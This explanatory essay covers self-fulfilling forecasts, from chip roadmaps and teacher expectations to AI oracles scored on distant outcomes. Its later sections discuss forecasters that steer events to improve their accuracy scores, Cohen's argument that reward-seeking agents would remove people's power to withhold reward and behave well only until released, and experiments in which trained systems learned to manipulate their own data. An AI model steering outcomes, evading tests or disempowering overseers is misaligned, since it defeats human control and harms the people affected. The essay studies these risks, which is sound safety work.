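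This roadmap had the features that the previous section associated with growing influence: companies renewed it, many of them acted on it, and new factories and machines take years to build. It could well have changed the chips made over the next decade, though hardly those made the next year.

The semiconductor roadmap may even have made progress faster than it predicted. The 1994 edition predicted chips with 180-nanometre features in 2001. The 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999, and manufacturers began selling the chips that year. Companies could treat a published date as the date by which their rivals would be ready, and try to beat it. But they might also have moved faster because demand for computers was booming, and the 1997 edition may simply have recorded the faster pace.

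It is much harder to say how much slower progress would have been without a roadmap. Moore's trend had already lasted more than 25 years before the first edition, although even then companies could aim for the trend without a formal plan. Other technologies have also improved steadily. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies and found that a steady exponential decline predicted later costs almost as well as the best rule. Most of those industries had no target as famous as Moore's law. The roadmap probably did bring some investments forward, because it was meant to coordinate suppliers, but the steady trend is weak evidence of how much. With one industry and no comparison group, we can't separate the roadmap's influence at five years from its influence at fifteen.

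### Teachers' expectations

In Rosenthal and Jacobson's school experiment, the children whom teachers expected to "bloom" gained 12.2 IQ points on average, against 8.4 for the comparison group. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades, where the gaps were about 15 and 10 points.

Critics doubted those gains. In *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, the psychologist Lee Jussim reports that the whole effect depended on bizarre outliers and on IQ scores outside the test's range. Jussim adds that the two sides disagree less than it seems, because critics think teachers' expectations have no effect on IQ, while supporters find a correlation that is often zero and never consistently much above 0.2.

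The evidence for an effect on schoolwork is better. Jones, an economist, used North Carolina records that included pupils' test scores and the scores their teachers expected. Jones compared the same pupils over time, isolated differences in expectations that the pupils had not caused, and found that higher expectations raised scores in grades four to eight. There was suggestive evidence that the effect was larger for younger pupils and in classes where one teacher taught both mathematics and reading.

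A small effect could still matter a great deal if it accumulated. Jussim estimates that when a teacher's expectation rises by one standard deviation, a pupil typically scores roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. Suppose the effect is 0.15 a year and a pupil has six teachers in a row whose expectations are one standard deviation higher. If nothing fades, the pupil ends up 0.9 standard deviations ahead, a very large advantage. If half of the accumulated lead disappears every year, the lead never reaches 0.3. There is a good argument for accumulation, since one teacher's optimism can improve a pupil's marks, which then give the next teacher a reason to be optimistic.

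Jussim and colleagues hypothesised that differences between pupils would increase each year, according to the description of their research grant on Grantome, a database of funded projects. The work led to a 1999 paper by Alison Smith, Jussim and Jacquelynne Eccles. In a later chapter, *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, Jussim lists it as one of four studies that tested accumulation in classrooms, along with Rosenthal and Jacobson's. None of the four found accumulation, and all found at least some evidence that the effects dissipated. In their 2005 review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Kent Harber had concluded more cautiously that the effects were typically small and "may be more likely to dissipate than accumulate", though possibly powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups.

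These results are good evidence against the idea that every small influence grows over time. They are weaker evidence about a forecast that stays in use, because pupils usually get a new teacher every year, who makes a new judgement. Teachers also have plenty of other information, including the child's actual work, which can weaken the effect of a false expectation. Experiments that gave teachers false information about pupils they had known for more than a couple of weeks found almost no effect on IQ.

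A forecast's influence also seems less likely to fade if a judgement changes the pupil's options. Researchers in Luxembourg followed 731 pupils for 40 years and found that teachers' judgements of them predicted many later outcomes, including how long the pupils stayed in education. The predictions became much weaker once the researchers allowed for school marks, so the teachers were mostly recognising achievement. The remaining association is consistent with a small lasting effect, in which a favourable judgement leads to more schooling, which improves later life. But the judgements weren't assigned at random, so the association may instead reflect something that the teachers noticed and the marks missed.

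### False popularity in a music market

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, reports an experiment in which 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some versions of the site showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. After a while, the researchers reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular song appeared first with the highest. Later downloads added to these false counts.

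A download count records past choices, but visitors can use it as a forecast of which songs they will enjoy. Salganik and Watts found that the false popularity of most songs became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the market's overall ranking did not stay inverted.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Of the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped counts, 20 had the worse song ahead after the swap, and its lead shrank in all 20. Later visitors downloaded the original top song more often than the song it had swapped with, by 75 downloads to 74 in one version of the site and 99 to 58 in the other, even though they had to scroll to the bottom of the page to reach it.

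The two findings are compatible. Salganik and Watts asked whether a false count made a song more popular than it would otherwise have been, while van de Rijt asked whether the song kept the lead it had been given. A song can stay more popular than it would have been for a long time, even as its lead shrinks. The researchers ended the experiment too early to see how far the lead would shrink.

Van de Rijt's explanation uses the same condition on the response function that determined whether a forecaster's revisions settle. A false lead can last only if people choose the inferior option at least as often as earlier people appear to have chosen it. Suppose 15 per cent would choose it without any information, but the published figure is 95 per cent. If people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent choose it. Once the number of new choices equals the number in the original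 count, the published figure has fallen to 75 per cent, and it keeps falling towards 15.

Van de Rijt ran a new experiment to observe the whole process, with 5,068 people and seven two-answer questions on subjects such as art, wallpaper, imaginary election candidates and environmental ideas. Without information about earlier choices, between 31 and 41 per cent of participants chose the less popular answer. Other participants saw a count that began with about 93 per cent in favour of that answer. Around half of the first 100 chose it, so the false count clearly influenced them. But later participants saw a lower share and fewer of them chose that answer. In all seven questions, the answer that was more popular without the count eventually won a majority. By a rough calculation from these figures, each extra percentage point in the published share raised the actual share by between a quarter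 and a third of a point, far below the one point needed to sustain the false lead.

The result was different in a version where popularity also limited what people could choose. Participants saw only the answers that two earlier participants had picked, so if both had picked the inferior answer, it was the only one available. The inferior answer locked in for two of the seven questions. Van de Rijt expects lock-in wherever people can't easily depart from the majority, for example in a bank run.

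Of the cases here, these experiments come closest to tracing influence over time, because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and recorded their successive choices. However, the experiments covered only a short period, and time in them is best measured by the number of later choosers. The researchers published the false count only once and let true choices dilute it, as in the earlier model of a forecast that people forget. If they had restored the 93 per cent figure every day, each new participant would have felt its full influence.

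A field experiment that van de Rijt describes suggests that the fading also occurs on real websites. Researchers gave randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter zero, one or four donations. Projects given four later attracted about eight times as many donations from others as projects given none, but the groups did not differ in how many projects reached their funding goal.

### The power to move clicks

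Online platforms can influence people far more quickly. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that any action available to it would cause.

Nobody can test every action a firm could take, but measuring the effect of one gives a lower bound on the firm's performative power. A search engine can always swap the first two items on a page, so its performative power is at least as large as the effect of that swap. *Performative Power* takes this effect from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving the same advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.48 clicks per hundred displays to an average of 2.33, an increase of 21 per cent.

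The earlier study used existing data, so it had to separate the effect of an advertisement's position from the possibility that better advertisements get better positions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 experiment that avoided this problem. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers compared which results the volunteers clicked.

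A ranking is a forecast of what the user will find relevant, and the user sees it seconds before deciding what to click. These measurements show that a forecast can influence people even over a short horizon if it reaches them just as they make a decision. They don't measure whether someone who clicked on the first result today will still prefer that website next year. The lower bound also assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. The music experiments show why that assumption could matter over time, since a platform that ranks by past clicks will show later users a page shaped by earlier users' clicks.

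### Fading in experiments, growth elsewhere

| Case | Did anyone vary the forecast or signal at random? | Horizons observed | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation forecasts | No | Quarters to years | Growth, then fading for inflation itself |
| Ebola projection | No | Four months | Unknown |
| COVID-19 forecasts | No | One to 20 weeks | Error grows, influence unknown |
| Chip roadmap | No | Up to 15 years | Growth is plausible |
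| Teachers' expectations | In some studies | Months to years | Fading |
| False popularity | Yes | Many successive choices | Fading, unless popularity limits choice |
| Search rankings | Yes, in the 2024 experiment | Seconds | Strong at once, later effect unknown |

The cases that fit growing influence are those where institutions kept using a forecast and needed years to act on it. The cases that fit fading influence are mostly experiments in which researchers gave people false information once and then let better information replace it. This difference may partly arise because researchers can plant a false download count for a few weeks but can't give half of the world's chipmakers a different roadmap for 15 years. Experiments are therefore more likely to include the conditions under which influence fades, so the fading they find may not be typical of forecasts that stay in use.

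None of these cases tests the effect of the horizon directly by publishing forecasts of the same outcome at different horizons and comparing the results with those of publishing no forecast. A health ministry could run such a test by randomly assigning regions to receive either no forecast or a forecast of their doctor shortage one, five or ten years ahead, and renewing only half of the forecasts each year. The full results would take ten years.

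## Why scoring a forecaster on distant outcomes can reward steering

A forecaster can influence an outcome without gaining from it, but AI-safety researchers worry about forecasters that do gain. An AI system could gain because its developer may train it, or choose between versions of it, based on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be.

### A machine that only answers questions

One proposal for using a very capable AI system safely is to only let it answer questions, which makes it what researchers call an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence maximises its reward, at least one possible answer would get people to release it, and release brings the highest reward. The oracle would then give that answer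 to any question. They argue for assuming the worst because nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

Forecasts can cause trouble even if the oracle has no way to escape. If investors ask which share will rise most next week, they may bid up whichever one the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it, so that the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Suppose a funder asks which of several research projects will succeed, and then funds the one the oracle names. The project may succeed because of the money, and nobody will learn how the others would have done with it.

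*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. But when people ask about future risks, they want a warning that helps them prevent the predicted outcome. If the oracle is scored on accuracy, it loses points when they succeed.

Abram Demski, an AI-safety researcher, wrote a story about this worry, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, and posted it on LessWrong in October 2019. In the story, a start-up is building a machine that will predict anything its customers ask about. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer, because its predictions of share prices will move them. For some questions, any of several answers would come true if the machine gave it, so the machine has to choose between futures. The inventor suggests that it could choose at random,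 but the intern thinks too much is at stake for that.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the problem as a causal chain in which the answer affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the reward. If the actual state of the world stops affecting the reward, the incentive to influence it disappears. For a forecaster scored on accuracy, the size of the incentive depends on the scoring rule and on how much the forecaster can influence the outcome.

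### What the Brier score rewards

Let *p* be the forecaster's report and *q* the probability of the event once people have reacted to that report. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is the formula given earlier for rain, except that *q* now depends on *p*. The second term is 0.24 when *q* is 0.6 but only about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99, so the forecaster gains by making the event very likely or very unlikely.

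Reporting any probability except 0.5 gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. After a report of 0.6, for example, its squared-error penalty is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the forecaster is better off by 0.20 if the event happens.

A forecaster with influence gains from steering only if it can change how unpredictable the outcome is, as the central bank's staff could in the inflation example. In the traffic example, if the number of cars varies randomly by the same amount whatever the service announces, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average turnout, plus a constant. The best-scoring forecast is then 40,000, which is also the correct one. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster that can change the probability q can nearly always change the unpredictability too, because the variance is q(1 − q).

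### The best report at different horizons

Suppose that 0.6 is the only correct forecast of some event, and that each point the forecaster adds to its report raises the probability by *w* points:

q = 0.6 + w(p − 0.6).

Here *w* is the forecaster's influence. Let it grow with the horizon as it did for the forecast that stayed published, so that w = 1 − 0.95^H after *H* months. A report of 0.6 always has an expected score of 0.24. The forecaster does best with these reports:

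| Months to the outcome | Influence | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.239 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.235 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.216 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The best report rises slowly at first, then very fast. It is 0.80 at ten months and 0.91 at eleven, and reaches 1.00 during the twelfth. Exaggerating loses the forecaster points because it opens a gap between the report and the true probability. As influence grows, the same exaggeration moves the probability closer to the report, which narrows the gap and reduces the penalty.

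Steering also gets harder to detect as the forecast horizon lengthens. At twelve months, the events that this forecaster calls certain happen only 78 per cent of the time, which anyone who checks its record will notice. At five years, they happen 98 per cent of the time, so its record looks excellent.

A small difference in expected score can determine whether the forecaster pushes an event's probability up or down. If the forecaster reported 0 at five years, the event's probability would fall to about 0.03 and the expected score would be 0.028. Reporting 1.00 would make the event almost certain and give an expected score of 0.018, a difference of about 0.01.

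The example keeps the earlier assumptions about a forecast that stays published. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the response function and chooses its report only to improve this score, and that people keep believing the forecaster even when it announces certainties. The response is linear, and the example makes the extreme assumption that nearly the whole population makes the forecast come true in the long run. If people reacted half as strongly, the best report would be 0.64 at twelve months and would not reach 1.00 until the forty-third month. A long horizon rewards steering only if the forecast's influence lasts that long. For the forecast that people forget, whose influence peaked at about 0.135, the best report never rises above 0.62.

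The direction of people's reaction matters even more. If the forecast is self-defeating, *w* is negative, and the forecaster can make the event more certain only by moving its report the other way. When *w* is −0.95, the best report is 0.57 and the resulting probability is 0.63. This improves the expected score by only 0.003, compared with 0.22 for the self-fulfilling forecast at five years. However strong the reaction, the best report stays within 0.05 of 0.6, because the report and the probability move in opposite directions and the error grows quickly. A ministry whose forecasts of doctor shortages reliably attract more students would therefore gain little by distorting them.

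The Brier score also penalizes false certainty unusually lightly. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, a forecaster that gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens. With this score, the best report at twelve months is 0.79, which makes the event's probability 0.69. At five years the best report is 0.997 and the probability is again 0.98, so the logarithmic score delays the exaggeration but does not prevent it.

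### How far the best report is from the truth

In the bank-run example, the best-scoring report was incorrect. Oesterheld and colleagues ask how common this is. They first prove that choosing a different proper scoring rule can't rule it out. For every strictly proper rule (one with no ties for the best report) and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some response function makes that forecast the only correct one while another report scores better. This can happen even when influence is below one everywhere, so that retraining would settle on the correct forecast.

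Their second result is that such cases are the rule. If nature draws a smooth response function at random from a reasonably varied family, then with probability one, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and best. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the reason is easy to see. At the best report, unless it is 0 or 1,

p − q = influence × (p − 1/2).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or the report is exactly one half. A randomly drawn response function will almost never meet either condition at a correct forecast.

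The same formula limits how dishonest the best report can be. Since *p* is at most 0.5 away from 0.5, the error is at most half the largest influence the forecaster has anywhere. A forecaster whose influence never exceeds 0.1 will be at most five percentage points off. In the example above, the formula gives the exact error at six months, which is about four points. At five years the limit is 48 points, but the actual error is only 2 because the report can't go above 1.

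A forecaster can have a small error and still have changed the outcome substantially. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distance from the best-scoring report to the correct forecast, but this bound grows without limit as influence approaches one. They show why with a response function under which the only correct forecast is 0.8. Below 0.8, the probability moves 0.97 points for every point the report moves. A report of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Reporting 0 instead lowers both the probability and the expected score to 0.024. The forecaster is then off by only 2.4 percentage points, but its choice of report has reduced the event's probability from 80% to 2.4%.

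For events with two outcomes, a developer can keep the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule in which the penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the probability of the event, at a rate *K*. The error is then at most the influence divided by *K*, so an influence of 0.5 and a permitted error of one percentage point require a *K* of 50. But with that *K*, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained on this score might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half, and the rule would be impractical for paying human forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has such uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

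The repair also makes the forecaster prefer some correct forecasts to others. A correct forecast gets a better exponential score when the event is more likely, so in the bank-run example the forecaster would prefer 0.9 to 0.1, though both are correct. The Brier score rates the two equally. A developer could reverse the preference by scoring the probability of no run instead, but would have to know in advance which outcome is good.

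With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, even if the developer knows the maximum influence. When influence is weak, the developer has to tolerate an error at least proportional to it. Most questions about the distant future have more than two answers, so this result is probably more important than the one for two outcomes.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the distances were above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast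 had more influence, but the correlation was only 0.31, and where the correct forecast lay mattered more.

These figures come from response functions that nobody has measured, so they show only that errors of five or ten points can occur without special conditions. They also depend on the forecaster knowing exactly how people will respond.

### Agents rewarded for distant results

Some AI systems are supposed to influence distant results. A developer who rewards a system for a company's profits in five years wants it to change those profits. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses "long-term planning agents". It defines them as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's interview with Michael Cohen). Cohen's main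 example is a reinforcement learner (a system trained to choose actions that bring high reward) with a long horizon.

They argue that if people can withhold an agent's reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take away that power. Cohen says in the interview that advanced reinforcement learners will be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it means eliminating anything that might threaten it. The full argument, from an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, needs several assumptions. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and to gather information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would be worthwhile, and trying this must not have too large a downside. It must also have some way to take control.

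Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be safe, but says nobody knows how to build them. Testing would not show whether an agent is safe, because a capable agent that recognised a test could behave well until its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

When a forecaster is rewarded for accuracy, its influence is a side effect that the developer didn't want, and no particular outcome is the goal. The forecaster in the five-year example gains almost as much from preventing the event as from causing it. Its effects are therefore less like the pursuit of a plan, but nobody has chosen the direction of those effects to benefit anyone.

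The amount a forecaster can gain by steering is also limited, because the best possible Brier score is zero. If an honest forecast of some event would be 2 per cent, perfect steering would improve the expected score by only about 0.02. Cohen would not find this very reassuring, because an agent that already has the highest possible reward can still spend effort on preventing interruptions to it. But that argument assumes an agent with many ways to act. A system that can only publish probabilities has fewer, though it might still influence how people record the result, as the patrols did for the crime forecasts.

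A forecaster fits the definition of a long-term planning agent, with reports in place of plans, if it chooses among possible reports by comparing the scores it expects them to earn in five years. A forecaster that just publishes its best estimate doesn't fit the definition, even if the question is about the next century.

A forecaster's incentive to steer events depends on when its reward is determined. Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and is rewarded only for what happens before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its advice will change the world outside, but it gains nothing from those changes. A forecaster scored on a distant outcome can gain from such changes, because its reward depends on the state of the world after the forecast has had years to affect it.

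### What training produces

The main objection to the argument so far is that training a system on a score need not produce a system that maximises it. Developers usually collect forecasts and results, then adjust the model so that its forecasts would have been closer to those results. The results are already fixed by then, so the adjustment does not account for how a different forecast might have changed them.

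The mathematics shows what this leaves out. When the forecaster raises its report slightly, the expected Brier score changes at a rate of

2(p − q) − 2 × influence × (p − 1/2).

The first part is learning and the second is steering. Ordinary training treats the outcome as a constant, which researchers call a "stop-gradient" on the outcome, so it follows only the first part. That part is zero when the report is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a local version of the earlier convergence result, for training that starts close to a correct forecast where influence is weak.

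Suppose a forecaster starts with the score-maximising report of 0.656 in the six-month example. The event then happens 61.5 per cent of the time, so retraining the model on those results lowers the report to 0.615. The next two rounds give 0.604 and 0.601, and the exaggeration soon disappears. At five years, the correction is much weaker. After a report of 1.00, the event happens 98 per cent of the time, so the first round lowers the report only to 0.98. Getting halfway back to 0.6 takes about fifteen rounds, or 75 years if each round has to wait for its results.

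No-regret learning also removes the reward for steering. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, regret is the difference between the forecaster's score and that of a rival who forecasts the same events and knows how likely each has become, but not whether it will happen. If the forecaster steers the world into a state that is easy to predict, its rival benefits too. A forecaster that reports 1.00 at five years has an expected score of 0.0184, while a rival who reports the true probability gets 0.0181, so the forecaster has a small regret. A forecaster that reports 0.6 gets a much worse score, 0.24, but has no regret because its rival gets the same score. Under fairly mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average error in the forecasts does. Other researchers define regret by scoring each alternative on the events it would itself have produced, and that version rewards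 steering.

In a prediction market, the reward for steering is small when many traders share the influence. Suppose the market's forecast is an average of the traders' reports, weighted by their money, and a scoring rule determines what each trader earns. A trader with 1 per cent of the money then has 1 per cent of the market's influence. If the market's influence is 0.5 and the rule is the Brier score, this trader's best report is within a quarter of a percentage point of the truth. When all the traders are small, the market's forecast is also close to correct. But a trader with most of the money still gains from exaggerating, and the market's forecast may then be less accurate than the small traders' reports.

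Other training methods bring the second part back. A common form of reinforcement learning tries different reports and makes those with better scores more frequent. In the five-year example, reports of 1.00 receive an average penalty of 0.018 and reports of 0.6 an average penalty of 0.24, so this method will favour 1.00 even if nothing in the system represents how the forecast affects people. Selecting among trained forecasters can have the same effect. A developer might use ordinary methods to train a hundred versions with different settings, then keep the one with the best record on live questions. If one of them happens to steer, its record will tend to be better.

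How easily a forecaster can learn from this reward depends on the horizon. At one month, the best report improves the expected score by about 0.00003, while a single forecast of 0.6 scores either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome. A developer would need an enormous number of forecasts for such a small advantage to show. At five years the advantage is thousands of times larger, but the scores take five years to arrive. A developer can avoid the wait by training on past questions with known results, but this training does not reward steering because the forecasts can't affect what has already happened.

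This seems to be a good answer to the claim that any forecaster trained for accuracy will learn to steer, but a weaker answer to the claim that one might. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that even if training sets the right incentives, a model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

### Choosing between correct forecasts

If training leads to correct forecasts and only one forecast is correct, the forecaster has no choice to make. In the bank-run example, more than one is correct, and the first published figure determines which one retraining reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than maximising the score, because the forecast is not chosen to serve an objective. But depositors can still lose their savings if the first figure happens to be too high. No-regret learning may not settle on one forecast, because a forecaster that alternates between correct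 forecasts also has no regret.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that an oracle trained this way may optimise outcomes to find a correct forecast, rather than merely drift towards one, and that this could have bad consequences. This hardly matters when the forecast is a single number. But most long written accounts of the next ten years would be wrong once people had read them, so a capable system might have to search for one that its readers would make come true.

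People who use a forecaster repeatedly can have the same effect without any search. Suppose someone keeps asking a machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, and the machine learns the pattern, especially the predictions that worked well as suggestions. Its next predictions are then easier to follow. Each update only makes the machine more accurate, but together the machine and its user make the user's life more predictable.

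A long horizon gives the forecaster a much wider choice of nearly correct forecasts. In the five-year example, only 0.6 is exactly correct, but the forecast influences the outcome so strongly that every forecast from 0 to 1 is within three percentage points of the probability it produces. Anyone who tolerates an error of that size would have to accept any forecast.

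## Whether scored forecasters steer in practice

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so anyone who can bring about the event can profit by buying first. Bringing it about can take very little effort. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), these words were part of an $84,000 market on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people had bet on what speakers would say during the call. There is no sign that Armstrong had money on it, but the market still affected its own outcome, because he had seen its list of words and could choose to say them.

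The computer scientists Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied the general problem in 2009, in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*. One of their examples is a company whose internal prediction market on a product's release gives employees a reason to sabotage the release. Suppose the company pays each employee $100 times one minus the Brier score of their forecast. An employee who puts the chance of an on-time release at 30 per cent earns $91 if the product is late and $51 if it is on time, and so gains $40 from a delay.

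The company could pay everyone a $100 bonus if the product is on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so employees still earn the most by reporting honestly, and a delay now costs every employee money. But the company has to pay the bonus to everyone who might cause a delay. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of avoiding bad incentives grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

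### Bets on outcomes that traders can change

In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the risk that a trader may misuse confidential information from the risk that a trader may have influence over the event itself. People often call both insider trading, but American commodities law treats them differently. Trading on private information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

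This left a gap for people who trade on their own plans. The former congressman George Santos traded a contract on the State of the Union address using his own information, so insider trading rules did not apply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, pursued him for manipulation instead. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* reports that he agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stay out of regulated markets for three years. Some exchanges go further than the law and forbid people to trade on events they can influence, even if they never use that influence.

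Some people break such a rule without steering. In May 2025 a candidate for governor posted videos that appeared to show him betting on his own candidacy on Kalshi. Kalshi's staff contacted him the same day, according to the CFTC (2026), and he admitted knowing that the trades were wrong. He had bet about $200, which is unlikely to have made him campaign any harder. Kalshi fined him $2,000 and took back $246.36 in profits, as A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* reports.

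*The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) uses the example of a basketball player to show when a bet is large enough to matter. The player earns $50,000 from his team for scoring at least 20 points, and holds a contract that pays him if he scores fewer. He does better by falling short only if the contract pays more than $50,000. A bet's effect therefore depends on what else the person stands to gain or lose. An AI system whose training rewards only its forecasting score has no competing incentive like the player's bonus to discourage it from steering outcomes.

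In April 2026 French police were investigating a case that looked much more like steering. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. On 6 April the sensor's reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different figures. Euronews (2026) reports that one user had bet heavily on a reading above 21°C, when the consensus was 18°C, and made almost €30,000.

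It happened again on 15 April. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 on an unusually high temperature and made a $21,398 profit. Those figures imply a market probability of about 0.5%. No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. People online suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport.

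If someone did heat the sensor, they did not need to change the weather in Paris, only the measurement, as with the police patrols and the crime forecasts. Tomorrow's temperature is therefore less safe to use for a scored forecast than it first appears, at least if the score depends on one instrument that anyone can reach.

People who bet on an event may also help to cause it for reasons unrelated to the bet. The CFTC charged an American serviceman with misusing government information, alleging that he helped to plan and carry out the military operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used what he knew to bet on it. He presumably would have followed his orders even without the bet.

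These cases are good evidence that some people will change an outcome, or its measurement, for money. They are weaker evidence that people do this through the forecasts themselves, since heating a sensor works just as well if nobody sees the bet. The suspected tampering paid off within a day, while a trader who wanted to steer an outcome five years away would have to tie up money for that long and hope that nobody else interfered. But an exchange would find slow influence much harder to notice, so the known cases are probably skewed towards quick and clumsy ones.

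### An experiment with learned systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported the founding experiment on machines. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own data. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the system does not act on it, even when doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues built very simple tasks in which a system could score better by predicting well or by changing what it had to predict, and tested which training methods led to the second.

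In the first task, a system predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and therefore perfectly predictable.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest predictions then have a total average squared error of 2. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the error on the second number from 1 to 1.25 but removes the error on the first. Steering therefore lowers the total to 1.25, even though the prediction is always too high.

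Ordinary training did not find this trick. It takes each round's outcome as given, so raising the second prediction only looks like a mistake.

Krueger and colleagues then added a common tuning method called population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest score, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly varies their settings, such as the speed of learning. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 gets an easier next round, so it scores better and is copied more often. With large populations, the systems often learned to steer, even though the scoring method hadn't changed and nobody had told them to consider the future.

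The second task is a prisoner's dilemma that a system plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the system to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Under ordinary training it nearly always did, but population-based training often led it to cooperate, giving up immediate reward to increase its future rewards.

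This happened even when the tuning method ranked the copies after every round, so ranking them over longer periods can't fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the method was also picking up a correlation between cooperation and current reward. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

An experiment to check this used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, with no outer loop of selection. In three of five runs, the system kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, so its estimated reward for cooperating was at least as high as for defecting. A developer can therefore set a system to ignore the future and still get one that acts as if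 future rewards counted.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They rotated the systems among copies of the environment, so that when one system made the next round easier, another benefited. This nearly eliminated steering in both tasks, except in a small population with very short intervals between rankings, where systems still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

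### Recommenders and chatbots

A third environment simulated a news site. A simple model predicted which article each user would click, and its score was its accuracy. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user remained, which made the audience very easy to predict.

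Krueger and colleagues found that the extra drift appeared only among models more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so a developer who tested only weak models could conclude that population-based training was safe. Context swapping did not work well here, even though the environment was far simpler than a real news site.

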